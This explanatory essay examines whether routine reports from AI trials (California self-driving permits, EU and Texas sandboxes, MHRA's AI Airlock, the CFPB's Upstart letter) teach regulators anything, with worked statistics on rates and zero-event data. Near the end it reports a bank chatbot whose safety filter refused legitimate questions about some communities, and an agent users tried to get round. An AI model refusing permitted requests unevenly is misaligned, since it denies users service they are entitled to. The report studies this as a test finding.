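# Routine reports from AI trials: do they teach regulators anything?

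## What are routine reports, and how are they supposed to inform a regulator?

California lets companies test self-driving vehicles on its public roads under permits. If a test vehicle crashes, the company must send a crash report to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). It must also report to the DMV every month, even if nothing went wrong. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the testing rules that the state adopted in April 2026, requires each company to report how many miles each vehicle drove itself on public roads. Companies that test with a driver on board must also list each time the driver took over because the driving system had failed, or file a statement that there were no such failures. Both filings are due in the middle of the following month.

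The monthly filing is a routine report, meaning a report that is due on a fixed schedule and describes ordinary operation, whether or not anything went wrong. The crash report is an incident report, which a particular harmful or dangerous event triggers. The company that has to submit either one is the filer. California's testing scheme is a trial, or pilot, meaning a limited use of an AI system in the real world, under a permit or a time limit, which the authorities allow partly to learn from it. The miles measure exposure, the amount of activity in which an event could have happened, which is the denominator of a rate. For an AI system that handled prescriptions, exposure would be measured in cases.

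Routine reports are due on a schedule and incident reports are due after an event, though both can contain much the same facts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, made this distinction in its proposal for a voluntary national programme called AV STEP. NHTSA (2025) proposed that companies report crashes and traffic offences as they occurred. Every quarter, they would report the number of vehicles, the miles driven by postcode and hour of day, hard braking, stranded vehicles that staff had to recover and unplanned interruptions to self-driving. The quarterly report would also include bumps too slight to count as crashes, since the agency saw less need to hear of them at once. NHTSA chose a quarterly schedule to balance the need for fresh data against the work of producing it.

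California's crash rule is an incident reporting scheme with a routine element, because a company must also report when it had no collisions in the reporting period. Without these nil returns, a regulator cannot tell whether a company had no collisions or forgot to file.

### From event to decision

A regulator learns something from a report only if someone defines the event, notices it when it happens, counts it, files the count, reads the filing, analyses it and brings the result to a decision. American road-safety reporting has had problems at most of these steps. The best-documented examples come from crash data, but a monthly report has to go through the same steps.

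California now requires reports of hard braking, which it defines as a drop in speed of at least 3 metres per second, at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more. Braking that misses any of these thresholds falls outside the rule, including a violent stop on a 25-mile-an-hour street outside a school. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department narrowed the definition so that harmless, even sensible, braking would not swamp the reports and mislead the public. Similarly, the list of takeovers leaves out cases where a driver takes over out of caution, with no system failure.

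Companies don't always know about the crashes they are supposed to report. NHTSA says its Standing General Order, in place since 2021, requires named companies to report certain crashes if they receive notice of them. But many cars with driver-assistance systems are privately owned and send little data to the manufacturer, which may never learn of a crash unless the owner gets in touch. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* gives two examples. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later, from a social media post, and of another in Philadelphia a month later, when federal investigators contacted the company. A robotaxi company that owns its whole fleet and receives its data should be better at detecting crashes.

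Crashes can also be counted more than once, because several companies may report the same one. NHTSA's *SGO 2021 01 Data Element Definitions* lists this limitation along with incomplete and unverified entries. Crash counts also need to be compared with miles driven, which the federal scheme does not collect. NHTSA notes that manufacturers have the figures for vehicles and miles but do not currently report them to the agency.

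Some information is also lost at filing, because companies may redact what they regard as confidential. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, has asked NHTSA to stop companies redacting whole crash narratives. In the same letter, IIHS (2026) proposes that a dataset should count as analysable if a researcher can download the latest version, run a program and see usable results, which it says is impossible with the federal crash data. For its own study, IIHS first excluded 25% of the unique records because the event had not happened on a public road, a human had been driving, or there had been no crash. It then excluded 78% of the remaining records because the crashes were milder than those human drivers usually report to the police, which left about one in six of the unique records.

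California has tried to prevent some of this with standard templates, machine-readable files and a requirement that companies describe the causes of failures in words a non-technical person can follow. Before making AV STEP participants report a piece of information, NHTSA planned to ask how feasible it would be to analyse it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) treats analysis of AI incidents as a young field and warns that collecting reports does not on its own produce learning or reduce risk.

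The last step is a decision by someone with the power to act. In California, the DMV can cut a company's fleet in a given area, shrink the area, shorten the hours or require a driver in the vehicle, and it can do so immediately if data or other evidence point to an imminent hazard. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds speed and weather limits to these options. A company that wants a restriction lifted has to submit data on how it fixed the problem. The DMV could therefore legally cut a fleet because of a monthly figure.

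A regulator learns nothing from a report if any one step fails. The DMV, for example, learns nothing from a perfectly kept mileage log that nobody there opens. A badly defined count can be worse than no count, because the regulator may receive it on time, analyse it competently and act on misleading results.

### What counts as success

Regulatory learning means a change in a regulator's knowledge that alters, or could alter, a permit, a rule, guidance, a restriction or a later request for data. A routine report succeeds if it caused such a change or could have.

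Reports can pass this test without changing the regulator's decision. Suppose a company's monthly takeover reports look steadily better and the DMV renews its permit, as it was inclined to do anyway. The reports pass only if some figure the company might plausibly have filed would have led the department to decide differently, for example by refusing the permit or attaching conditions. Neither meeting the filing duty nor filing a large amount of data shows by itself that the reports pass.

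This standard is fairly narrow because it excludes benefits that don't inform a regulator. For example, a company that has to log every system failure may well take more care over them, even if no official ever reads the log. The standard is also lenient in one respect, since it does not require the resulting decision to be a good one.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), who study measurement, make a similar argument in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. They say evaluators of AI systems in use too often start from whatever data they have, instead of first settling the decision or claim and then working out what evidence would support it.

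### Four uses for the same report

What a regulator needs from a report depends on how it will use it. The most direct use is supervising one company, whose results can be compared with its own earlier ones. NHTSA noted, from experience with this kind of data, that periodic reports can identify the junctions a particular system has difficulty with, or show how the same operation performs as the seasons change. The DMV has gone further and let reporting replace some of the paperwork for permits. It dropped a proposal that companies submit every specific route they planned to use, and said it would judge whether a system could handle its territory partly from the regular data and its power to request information about incidents.

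Regulators can also use routine reports to write general rules, a use the car industry accepts in principle. In its response to AV STEP, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), the trade body for carmakers and their suppliers, wanted the programme to give NHTSA data for future rules. But a rule covers every company, so the figures have to mean the same thing from one filer to the next, and usually they don't. Companies test different vehicles on different roads with different strategies, and as Lin and colleagues point out, the resulting rate mixes the system's behaviour with the conditions it met. Regulators may therefore be unable to rank two operators using data that are good enough for monitoring either one.

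The third use of routine reports, informing the public, carries the greatest risk of misreading. In February 2026 California's DMV announced that test vehicles had covered more than 9 million miles in the year to the end of November 2025. It also published the companies' yearly reports of disengagements, the times a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or other concern. The DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) cautions that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. NHTSA had the same worry about AV STEP and proposed that each participant disclose how its reported miles compared with the rest of its operations. Otherwise, a company might enter only its easiest service and let readers assume it represented all its operations.

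The remaining use, deciding what to ask next, can rely on weaker data than the others. After any reported takeover, the DMV may require supplementary technical information, including sensor records from up to 30 seconds before the event. Four failures at one junction in a month would be a good reason to request those records, even though they would prove very little about a driving system. A monthly report that prompted such a request would meet the standard above.

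### The case for

Supporters of routine reports start from the fact that incident reports alone don't show how much a system was used. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) illustrates the problem with California's self-driving data. From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents stayed roughly flat, but the cars drove more, so the rate per autonomous mile fell. The paper could calculate that rate because companies had reported their mileage to the DMV. A regulator with only incident reports could not have known about the improvement, and could equally have missed a rising rate in a shrinking fleet.

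The same limit applies to the aviation incident reports that NASA collects through a voluntary scheme. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes NASA's own position that these reports cannot be used to estimate the total frequency of incidents or a stable trend. For road vehicles, IIHS wants to close this gap by requiring companies to report monthly miles by location for their entire fleet.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends incident reporting for AI partly because it would narrow the information gap between government and industry. That reasoning applies at least as well to reporting exposure. Journalists, police officers and victims can all tell a regulator about a crash, but the company generally keeps the records of miles driven between crashes on its own servers.

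The other main argument for routine reports is that they provide evidence sooner. Severe harms are so rare that Lin and colleagues put the driving needed to show a statistical difference in them at hundreds of millions of miles, compared with the roughly 9 million that all of California's test vehicles drove in a year. A regulator who relies on deaths alone may not have an answer until long after the trial has ended. Hard braking and takeovers turn up much sooner, but supporters have to assume that at least some of them predict the rare harms.

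### The case against

Industry's main complaint is burden. In its *Public Comments* (2026) on the federal crash scheme, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that NHTSA, in estimating the burden, counts only the reports it receives, which it forecast at 3,704 a year for driver-assistance systems, although companies have to examine every crash they hear of to find out whether it qualifies. Under a separate federal scheme, manufacturers submitted an average of about 18,000 crash claims and notices a year between 2018 and 2022, though not all of those involved driver assistance. The Alliance adds that nobody has tried to show that the work produces a proportionate gain in safety. These figures concern incident reports, so they transfer only loosely to a monthly mileage total, which a company with a connected fleet can presumably produce with little effort. They are more relevant to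 routine reports that require a person to classify each event.

The second complaint is that the reports are noisy, and California's regulator, the DMV, has accepted much of it. Companies told the DMV that drivers switch off self-driving mode for many routine reasons, and it agreed that counting those occasions gave it no meaningful insight into safety. The replacement, a list of takeovers after system failures, is deliberately shorter.

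The worry about false reassurance comes more from people who want to use the data than from industry. When NHTSA proposed collecting takeover rates, it acknowledged that a low rate may mean only that a company drives on easy roads. The agency also saw that relying too much on the rate could discourage test drivers from taking over when safety required it. The reports would then improve while the testing became more dangerous. According to Lin and colleagues, a lower count is not evidence of greater safety until someone has established the link between the two.

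IIHS and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation both criticize the largest defect in the federal crash data, which is that the figures come without miles driven. IIHS wants companies to report the miles. The Alliance concludes that the data are too weak for sound policy and that NHTSA should ask for less, starting by ending reports on driver-assistance systems. It would support a single national repository of useful, objective data on self-driving vehicles if states and cities could no longer impose their own reporting requirements, which would presumably end California's monthly reports.

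NHTSA's proposed AV STEP programme might have tested some of this nationally. NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026 after concluding from the comments that few companies would join, so no company ever filed one of the programme's quarterly reports. Crowell's law firm alert *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes the Alliance's warning that for most applicants the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefit of taking part. Other objections also contributed, including a dispute over the independent assessors the programme relied on. The National Safety Council had wanted NHTSA to make the programme compulsory, which would have removed the problem of low participation.

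## Which AI trials must file routine reports, and what has come of them?

NHTSA never received a report under AV STEP, but other authorities that host AI trials have set their own reporting requirements. Many of these trials take place in a regulatory sandbox, a scheme that lets a company test a product under supervision, often with some rules relaxed. European sandboxes mostly don't collect regular reports, as California does on self-driving cars and Utah does on AI prescribing. The company works with the regulator for some months, and one or both write an account at the end. Texas is closer to California's approach. California's 2025 frontier AI law also requires periodic risk summaries, but these cover a developer's models in general, not trials.

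### Quarterly reports in Texas

Texas created its sandbox in a 2025 AI law, and the scheme took effect on 1 January 2026. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* requires each participating company to report every quarter to the Department of Information Resources (DIR), the state's technology agency. Each report must include performance metrics for the system, updates on how the system mitigates its risks, and feedback from consumers and other affected people who use it.

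The reporting provision does not specify which metrics to use or require the number of cases the system handled. A company could therefore file an error rate without showing whether it came from 50 cases or 50,000, and two companies could measure performance in ways that DIR cannot compare. DIR may be able to settle these requirements when it admits a company. The user feedback could alert DIR to harms that the company's metrics miss, although the company collects the feedback and passes it on.

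DIR must keep trade secrets and other sensitive information confidential, so much of what companies file may never become public. Its annual report goes directly to the legislature, which could change the sandbox or the AI law. The report must include the number of companies testing a system, but that count would be of little use to legislators, so the report's value depends largely on how much of the quarterly data DIR analyses and passes on.

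The scheme has not yet completed its first year, so it is too early to judge the results. DIR also runs a separate sandbox for public bodies. Industry Insider's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies* describes its early work, which is not evidence about the company scheme.

### Exit reports and yearly reports in the EU

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, originally by 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the deadline to 2 August 2027.

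Article 57 of the Act, reproduced as amended in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, sets no timetable for companies to report on their trials. The national authority does most of the writing, and gives each company that finishes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons learned. The company can use this report when it seeks approval for its product, and the bodies that assess the product must take it positively into account. Because the report can help the company win approval, the authority may be reluctant to dwell on what went badly.

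Access to exit reports is also limited. The European Commission and the European AI Board, through which member states coordinate, can read one only if the company agrees, and publishing it requires the authority's agreement as well. Companies with disappointing results have the most reason to refuse, so the reports that are shared will probably make the trials look more successful than they were.

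National authorities must also report every year to the Board and to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI. The reports cover incidents, good practice, lessons learned and recommendations, including on revising the AI Act itself. Authorities must publish them in full or as abstracts, and the Commission must take them into account "where appropriate". The reports are routine in that they follow a schedule, but they describe sandboxes, not the daily operation of any one system. The first is due a year after a sandbox opens, so a country that opens one on the last permitted day would not report until August 2028.

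Article 60 also lets companies test high-risk AI systems in the real world outside a sandbox. The 2026 amendment extended this option from uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as certain uses in employment, to AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law. The company must tell the national market surveillance authority if it suspends or ends the test, and must report the final outcomes, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60*. The authority therefore gets results at the end of the test, by which time California would have months of mileage data.

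The European Commission must set the detailed sandbox rules in an implementing act, a more technical law that applies the main one. Its draft, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), would require authorities to keep records of each project and allow them to request more information from companies where supervision required it. It would also make the potential for regulatory learning one of the criteria for choosing participants. Under these rules, one authority could demand monthly figures from a company while another could choose not to.

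The draft was unclear about publication. Two of its paragraphs dealt with publishing exit reports or their key findings, and the EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2026), asked whether the second applied only when a company had refused to publish the whole report. If so, authorities could release a trial's main findings over the company's objection, which would remove much of the bias towards good news. The supervisor also noted that the draft told authorities to publish their yearly reports, while the Act lets them publish abstracts.

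The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (April 2026) noted that the Commission had still not adopted an implementing act, leaving member states to design sandboxes and train staff on their own. It also warned that companies might pick the least strict sandbox. A later draft, which Europalov reproduces, calls for outcomes to be shared widely to support regulatory learning.

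In August 2025 only Spain had a sandbox running, according to the parliamentary figures in Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026). Five other countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and sixteen had announced no plans.

On 4 December 2026 member states agreed a recommendation on common principles for sandboxes of all kinds. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that the text sets minimum elements for a shared framework and includes a request that governments keep administrative burdens low for authorities and innovators. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, argues that the Commission's proposal, though it appeared modest and non-binding, could simplify regulation from the bottom up. For reporting, the request to keep burdens low probably matters more, since it gives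 authorities a reason not to demand frequent data.

### Health pilots in Britain and the United States

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs a sandbox for AI medical devices called the AI Airlock. Its pilot ran from April 2024 to March 2025. A second phase, which ran until March 2026, covered seven technologies, including AI for clinical note-taking (MHRA, *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare*, 2026).

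Phase 2 of the AI Airlock sandbox produced two reports. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* collects the companies' case studies. The MHRA helped shape the hypotheses and advised on how to test them, but the companies did all the testing and analysis, and the agency warns readers not to treat the case studies as its policy. The MHRA then wrote its own account, the *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report*, with insights and recommendations for changing the rules.

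Company case studies and the MHRA's programme report are easy to confuse because both carry the agency's name. A case study is evidence of what the company found and chose to emphasise. The programme report is better evidence of what the regulator learned, because the MHRA commits itself to conclusions there, though it states that the report is not formal guidance.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) trades leniency for data more explicitly. Its TEMPO pilot covers digital health devices in general, not only those that use AI. Manufacturers can ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before marketing, when they offer their devices through a linked Medicare programme for chronic disease. In return, they must collect, monitor and report real-world data on the devices. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO Digital Health Devices Pilot* states that the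 agency has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices work for the uses in the pilot.

*FDA launches TEMPO pilot*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, adds that participants must later submit a marketing application. This is valuable because an official will eventually have to make a decision about the same device the company has been reporting on. The data could still be poor or incomplete, but they are less likely to go unread than a report that no decision follows.

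| Scheme | Document | Author | When | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas sandbox | Quarterly report | Company | Every three months | DIR, which must protect sensitive content |
| Texas sandbox | Annual report | DIR | Yearly | State legislature |
| EU sandboxes | Exit report | National authority | At the end of a project | Commission and Board if the company agrees; the public if the authority also agrees |
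| EU sandboxes | Annual report | National authority | Yearly, from a year after opening | AI Office and Board; the public, at least in abstract |
| EU testing outside sandboxes | Notice of final outcomes | Company | At the end of a test | National market surveillance authority |
| AI Airlock | Case study | Company | After each phase | Public |
| AI Airlock | Programme report | MHRA | After each phase | Public |
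| TEMPO | Real-world data | Manufacturer | While patients use the device | FDA |

### What came of the Upstart letter

Most of these schemes are too new to have a record, but an older arrangement in consumer lending ran for almost five years and ended publicly. In 2017 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued its first no-action letter, a statement that an agency does not intend to act against a company over a practice the company has described. The letter went to Upstart, a lender whose AI model used data beyond the usual credit record to decide who got a loan and at what price.

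In exchange, Upstart had to report lending and compliance information to the Bureau regularly. CFPB's *Supporting consumer-friendly innovation* says this condition was meant to reduce the risk to consumers and to help the Bureau understand how alternative data and modelling techniques affect lending decisions in practice. The Bureau had opened a public inquiry into alternative data a few months earlier, so this scheme, unlike many others, began with a question that the reports could help to answer.

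The public saw some of the results in 2019. Upstart reported that its model had helped it approve 27% more loans, at annual percentage rates averaging 16% lower, according to Banking Dive. The Bureau wrote that tests had shown no disparities requiring further fair-lending analysis. The approval and price figures were encouraging, but Upstart had a strong interest in the letter's success.

The Bureau renewed the letter in 2020. It promised that, while the letter remained in force, it would not make supervisory findings or bring actions against Upstart for discrimination under the federal equal credit law, or for unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022). Upstart had to notify the Bureau before making any significant change to the model.

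That duty led to the end of the arrangement. In April 2022 Upstart told the Bureau that it planned to add a significant number of new variables to the model. The Bureau wanted to review the change, and agreed in its order that a review would prevent Upstart from making quick business decisions about the model. Upstart asked to be released, and the Bureau terminated the letter in June. Upstart said it left because it needed to keep its risk models accurate during a period of significant economic change. It also mentioned changing priorities at the Bureau, which was replacing its Office of Innovation.

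A law firm's later review made the 2019 result less reassuring. National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities* reports that the firm found racial disparities in approvals in the first quarter of 2022 and in a set of data from the third quarter of 2021, both while the no-action letter was in force. A critic quoted in the article saw this as a possible weakness of no-action letters in general.

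The review shows that a good result for one version of a model can go out of date while the legal protection continues. It does not show that the Bureau was wrong in 2019, because the data came from later years and the model may have changed by then. It is unclear whether the Bureau had already learned of similar disparities from Upstart's regular reports.

The Upstart reports probably count as regulatory learning, though only barely. If the 2019 tests had found serious disparities, the Bureau could hardly have renewed the letter on the same terms. But the clearest effects concerned Upstart alone, and a one-off notice of a planned change, rather than anything in the regular reports, ended the arrangement. The letter's larger purpose was to teach the Bureau about alternative data across the credit market, and there is much less evidence that it did.

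### Have sandbox reports changed any rules?

Spain offers the most direct example of a sandbox producing guidance. Its AI supervisor hosted 12 high-risk systems and used the experience to publish guidelines in December 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). This meets the standard for regulatory learning, since other companies now have advice from the trial. It is harder to tell how much of that advice came from documents the companies filed and how much from officials working alongside them.

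Britain's MHRA passed the findings to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which it launched in September 2025 to advise on a new framework, according to the agency's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025). The MHRA has also said that the reports will inform the design of a third phase of the Airlock. These are the agency's own statements, and they do not establish that the findings changed any rule.

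The Airlock is also a small and selective source. The agency took 4 of 36 applicants for the pilot and 7 of 51 for the second phase, according to Datasphere Initiative's *MHRA* (2026). Regulators can learn from eleven hand-picked products where the existing rules fit AI badly, but they can't use them to estimate failure rates for AI medical devices in general.

Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026), in *MARLA*, cite a 2025 review by Allen of a decade of financial sandboxes, which are older than AI ones. The review found limited evidence that benefits to participating firms led to improvements in the wider regulatory system. Buscemi and colleagues conclude that authorities need to set objectives in advance, keep negative results, report evidence in comparable forms and have a way for findings to influence guidance or rules. The EU's exit reports meet these conditions poorly, because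 a company can keep an unfavourable one from the Commission and the Board.

One explanation is that sandboxes are designed primarily to help the regulated companies learn, so that they can manage the risks to their innovation and investment plans, as Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*. Governments often also want sandboxes to serve industrial policy. Evidence for revising the law then has to come from elsewhere or be collected deliberately.

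Lewis and colleagues mapped how information from companies' compliance work and their dealings with authorities could feed into more than twenty activities that revise the rules, such as writing standards or updating the list of high-risk uses. They found likely links almost everywhere, but also found that the Act leaves coordination unclear. In Ireland, for example, ten agencies and departments oversee the product-safety laws that the Act builds on, and nine other bodies protect fundamental rights. What one body learns may never reach the others, so the researchers want authorities to publish findings in formats that others can search and combine. The paper analyses the text of the Act, so it describes possible flows of information rather than observed ones.

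Buscemi and colleagues report a pilot that shows how a finding can stall. Covenance, an Italian start-up, tested an AI agent that helps companies assess risks to personal data. The pilot belonged to EUSAiR, an EU initiative that helps member states develop sandboxes, and whose legal experts acted as the national authority. Covenance found that its system was vulnerable to users who tried to get round its checklist, and added safeguards. The experts learned that the company had to pay all the computing costs of large-scale testing, which limited how much it could test and how far anyone could generalise from the results.

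That is a useful lesson for anyone designing a sandbox, because it means the evidence will favour whatever well-funded companies can afford to test. The paper says only that this finding would be sent on to the AI Office. Its authors, one of whom works at the AI Office, acknowledge that without a clear way to pass it up, the finding would remain an anecdote in one exit report. They also point out that formal evidence under the Act will take time, because the 2026 amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

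Their other pilot, at the bank Banque Internationale à Luxembourg, found the sort of problem that a routine report might catch. The researchers ran thousands of tests on the bank's customer chatbot and found no overt discrimination. But its safety filter refused some legitimate questions that mentioned particular communities, while equivalent questions about others were answered. The bank decided to adjust the chatbot. The Act would not treat the problem as a serious incident, so the bank did not have to file an incident report, and other banks with similar chatbots might not hear of it.

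## What can reports of ordinary operation show, and what can they not?

A routine report could have exposed the Luxembourg chatbot's uneven refusals only if it covered enough conversations, and the right ones. Fairly simple statistics give the number needed, but it is harder to tell whether the conversations are the right ones, and more data of the same kind does not help.

### Counts, rates and exposure

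Most routine reports contain counts, such as takeovers or wrong prescriptions, which a regulator has to divide by exposure, such as miles driven. Suppose a company reports 4 takeovers in January and 8 in February. If its cars drove 10,000 miles in January and 40,000 in February, the rate halved, from 0.4 to 0.2 takeovers per 1,000 miles.

The lack of mileage in the federal crash data limited IIHS's own study. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that, after exclusions, the crashes from 2021 to 2024 included 89 involving the robotaxi company Waymo, 50 involving Cruise (then General Motors' robotaxi company) and 10 involving Zoox (another robotaxi developer). Only Waymo published its driverless mileage, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. Without Cruise's mileage, IIHS could not tell whether 50 crashes was a good record or a terrible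 one.

The denominator must also include only cases where the event could have happened. An AI prescribing system, for example, can miss a dangerous drug interaction only if the patient already takes another drug. If it misses 2 interactions in 1,000 cases, but only 100 of those patients take another drug, its error rate is 2%, not 0.2%.

### When nothing has gone wrong

A small trial of a fairly safe system will often record no serious errors. Suppose a system handles 250 cases and none goes wrong. If the true error rate were 0.1%, this would happen 78% of the time, so the result is compatible with that rate. If the true rate were 5%, it would happen about three times in a million, so the regulator can safely rule that rate out. The highest rate that the regulator cannot rule out lies between the two.

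Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. They rule out any rate that would have produced such a clean run less than 5% of the time. Call the true rate p and the number of cases n. The chance that one case goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent cases all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The line therefore falls where:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p is about 3, and p is about 3/n.

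This is the rule of three, which gives 3/250, or 1.2%, for 250 clean cases. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting complication rates of zero for new keyhole operations. They credit it to the statistician Hanley and advise using it for more than 30 cases.

The 1.2% is an upper 95% confidence limit, so the true rate may be far lower or even zero. One error in 250 cases would raise the limit to about 1.9%.

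By the same rule, a regulator needs about 30,000 error-free cases to show that errors happen in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. A trial that handled 250 cases a month would take ten years to reach that number.

A regulator could combine twelve error-free months of 250 cases into 3,000 cases, which would bring the limit down to 0.1%, but only if the system stayed the same all year. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems for Britain's defence laboratory, state that tests can support a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software. On that strict view, a company that updated its system every month would have twelve separate results, each leaving an error rate of up to 1.2% possible. A regulator may reasonably judge that a small update changed little, but that judgement requires knowledge of the update,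 which a monthly error count does not supply.

Other evidence can shorten the wait. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that an analyst who has seen no events should use everything already known about the likely rate. They also warn that a cautious limit can cause problems in later calculations. For instance, an official who took the 1.2% as a forecast would expect 1,200 errors among the next 100,000 patients, even though the trial had none. Earlier evidence, such as laboratory tests, is difficult for a regulator to use because it often comes from the company that wants the permit.

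### What checking a sample misses

These sums assume that somebody would have noticed every error. That is a fair assumption for crashes, but a wrong prescription or a wrongly refused loan may look like any other decision until a person checks it. Checking every decision takes a lot of work, so reviewers often look at only a sample.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, ten of them wrong, and reviewers check a random 100. Each wrong decision has a 90% chance of not being checked, so the chance that reviewers check none of the ten is about 0.9^10, or 35%. In that case, the company could truthfully report that reviewers agreed with every decision they checked, even though ten wrong decisions went through.

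The agreement rate, the share of decisions that a human reviewer endorses, is easy to read too much into. If a reviewer checks 100 decisions from a batch of 1,000 and finds no errors, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the error rate at about 3%, or 30 wrong decisions in the batch. An official who divided by all 1,000 decisions instead of the 100 checked would put the limit at 0.3%, which is ten times too low. If 1% of decisions were wrong, a reviewer would need to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one error.

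Reviewers also miss errors. If they recognise only four out of five, the chance that the check of 100 finds nothing rises to about 45%. The arithmetic also applies only to a random sample. A company that chose which decisions to send for review could produce almost any agreement rate. Utah's AI prescribing trial reduces human review in phases, so a report of no errors becomes weaker evidence as fewer decisions are checked, even though it looks the same.

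### Nuro's two years

Nuro develops self-driving technology and tests it in California. *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles*, a press release from the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, compares the reports Nuro filed with the DMV for 2024 and 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven in self-driving mode | 210,544 | 157,561 |
| Disengagements | 103 | 244 |
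| Disengagements per 1,000 miles | 0.49 | 1.55 |
| Miles per disengagement | 2,044 | 646 |

The rate was about 3.2 times as high in 2025. A regulator should first check whether chance could explain the increase. When events happen independently, a count typically varies by about its square root, so going roughly twice that far on either side gives a 95% range. That range is 83 to 123 disengagements for 2024 and 213 to 275 for 2025. Even with the top of the 2024 range and the bottom of the 2025 range, the rate per mile more than doubled. The standard calculation for a ratio of two rates gives a 95% interval of about 2.5 to 4.0.

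Disengagements may not be independent. One badly mapped junction could cause a dozen in a week, which would make the counts vary more than the formula assumes. Even if this doubled the margin of error, the interval would still run from about 2 to 5, so chance would not explain the result.

The totals show that something changed, but not that Nuro's system got worse. Bloomfield and colleagues list several things that can change a disengagement rate even if the system drives as well as before. The cars may have moved from motorways to crowded city streets. The company may have been testing a new component. Some drivers take over more readily than others, and the same drivers may take over less as they come to trust the car. Engineers may have changed the point at which the system hands back control by itself. Some companies also leave out takeovers they consider unnecessary, so a change in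 counting would look like a change in driving.

Nuro's programme was changing. In July 2025 it announced a partnership with Uber and the carmaker Lucid to develop a robotaxi, according to Electrek's *Uber begins early test rides of Lucid Gravity robotaxis* (2026). Engadget's *Nuro approved to test its driverless Uber robotaxis on California roads* reports that Nuro already had a permit for driverless deliveries with a purpose-built vehicle, and that the permit was later updated to cover the Lucid cars. A company preparing a new vehicle for a harder job might well see more disengagements for a while, which would fit the figures, but the figures would also fit a system that got worse.

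The DMV could investigate further, because it receives more than yearly totals. According to *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021), the reports identified each vehicle, gave the place, date and cause of each disengagement, and listed each vehicle's monthly mileage. With that detail an analyst could see whether the rise began in a particular month or came from a few new vehicles. The tripling is a very good reason to do that analysis and to send Nuro questions, though on its own it would be a poor reason to take away a permit.

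Comparisons between companies are even weaker. In the same reports, Waymo had 174 disengagements in about 3.3 million test miles and Zoox had 20 in about 1.2 million. Waymo's rate was about 3.2 times Zoox's, the same ratio as between Nuro's two years, and again too large to be explained by chance. Few people would conclude that Waymo's system is three times as bad, and the California DMV cautions against this kind of comparison.

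### Where compliance data and evaluation part ways

Lin and colleagues generalise from cases like these, arguing that a regulator can draw an invalid conclusion from accurate reports because the data came from a process designed for monitoring and the conclusion requires an evaluation. They describe several mismatches between monitoring and evaluation.

Routine reports count events, which don't directly measure the capability the regulator cares about. In a self-driving car trial, for example, a disengagement means that the driver or the system ended automated driving, but safety depends on what would have happened otherwise. Bloomfield and colleagues cite simulations by Google and Waymo in which only about 1 in 5 manual disengagements would have ended in a collision if the driver had not intervened. A low count can also hide danger, because failures that nobody noticed, or that another part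 of the car made up for, may never be reported.

Another mismatch is missing or badly chosen exposure, as with Cruise's 50 crashes. A third is a difference in the conditions of use. Waymo publishes estimates of how often human drivers crash in its service areas, weighted towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For crashes with a reported injury, the human rate is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. If a fleet drove exactly like the local humans, its injury-crash rate would more than triple when it moved from Phoenix to San Francisco, a bigger change than the one in Nuro's figures. Disengagements are not crashes, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests how much the setting alone can change a rate.

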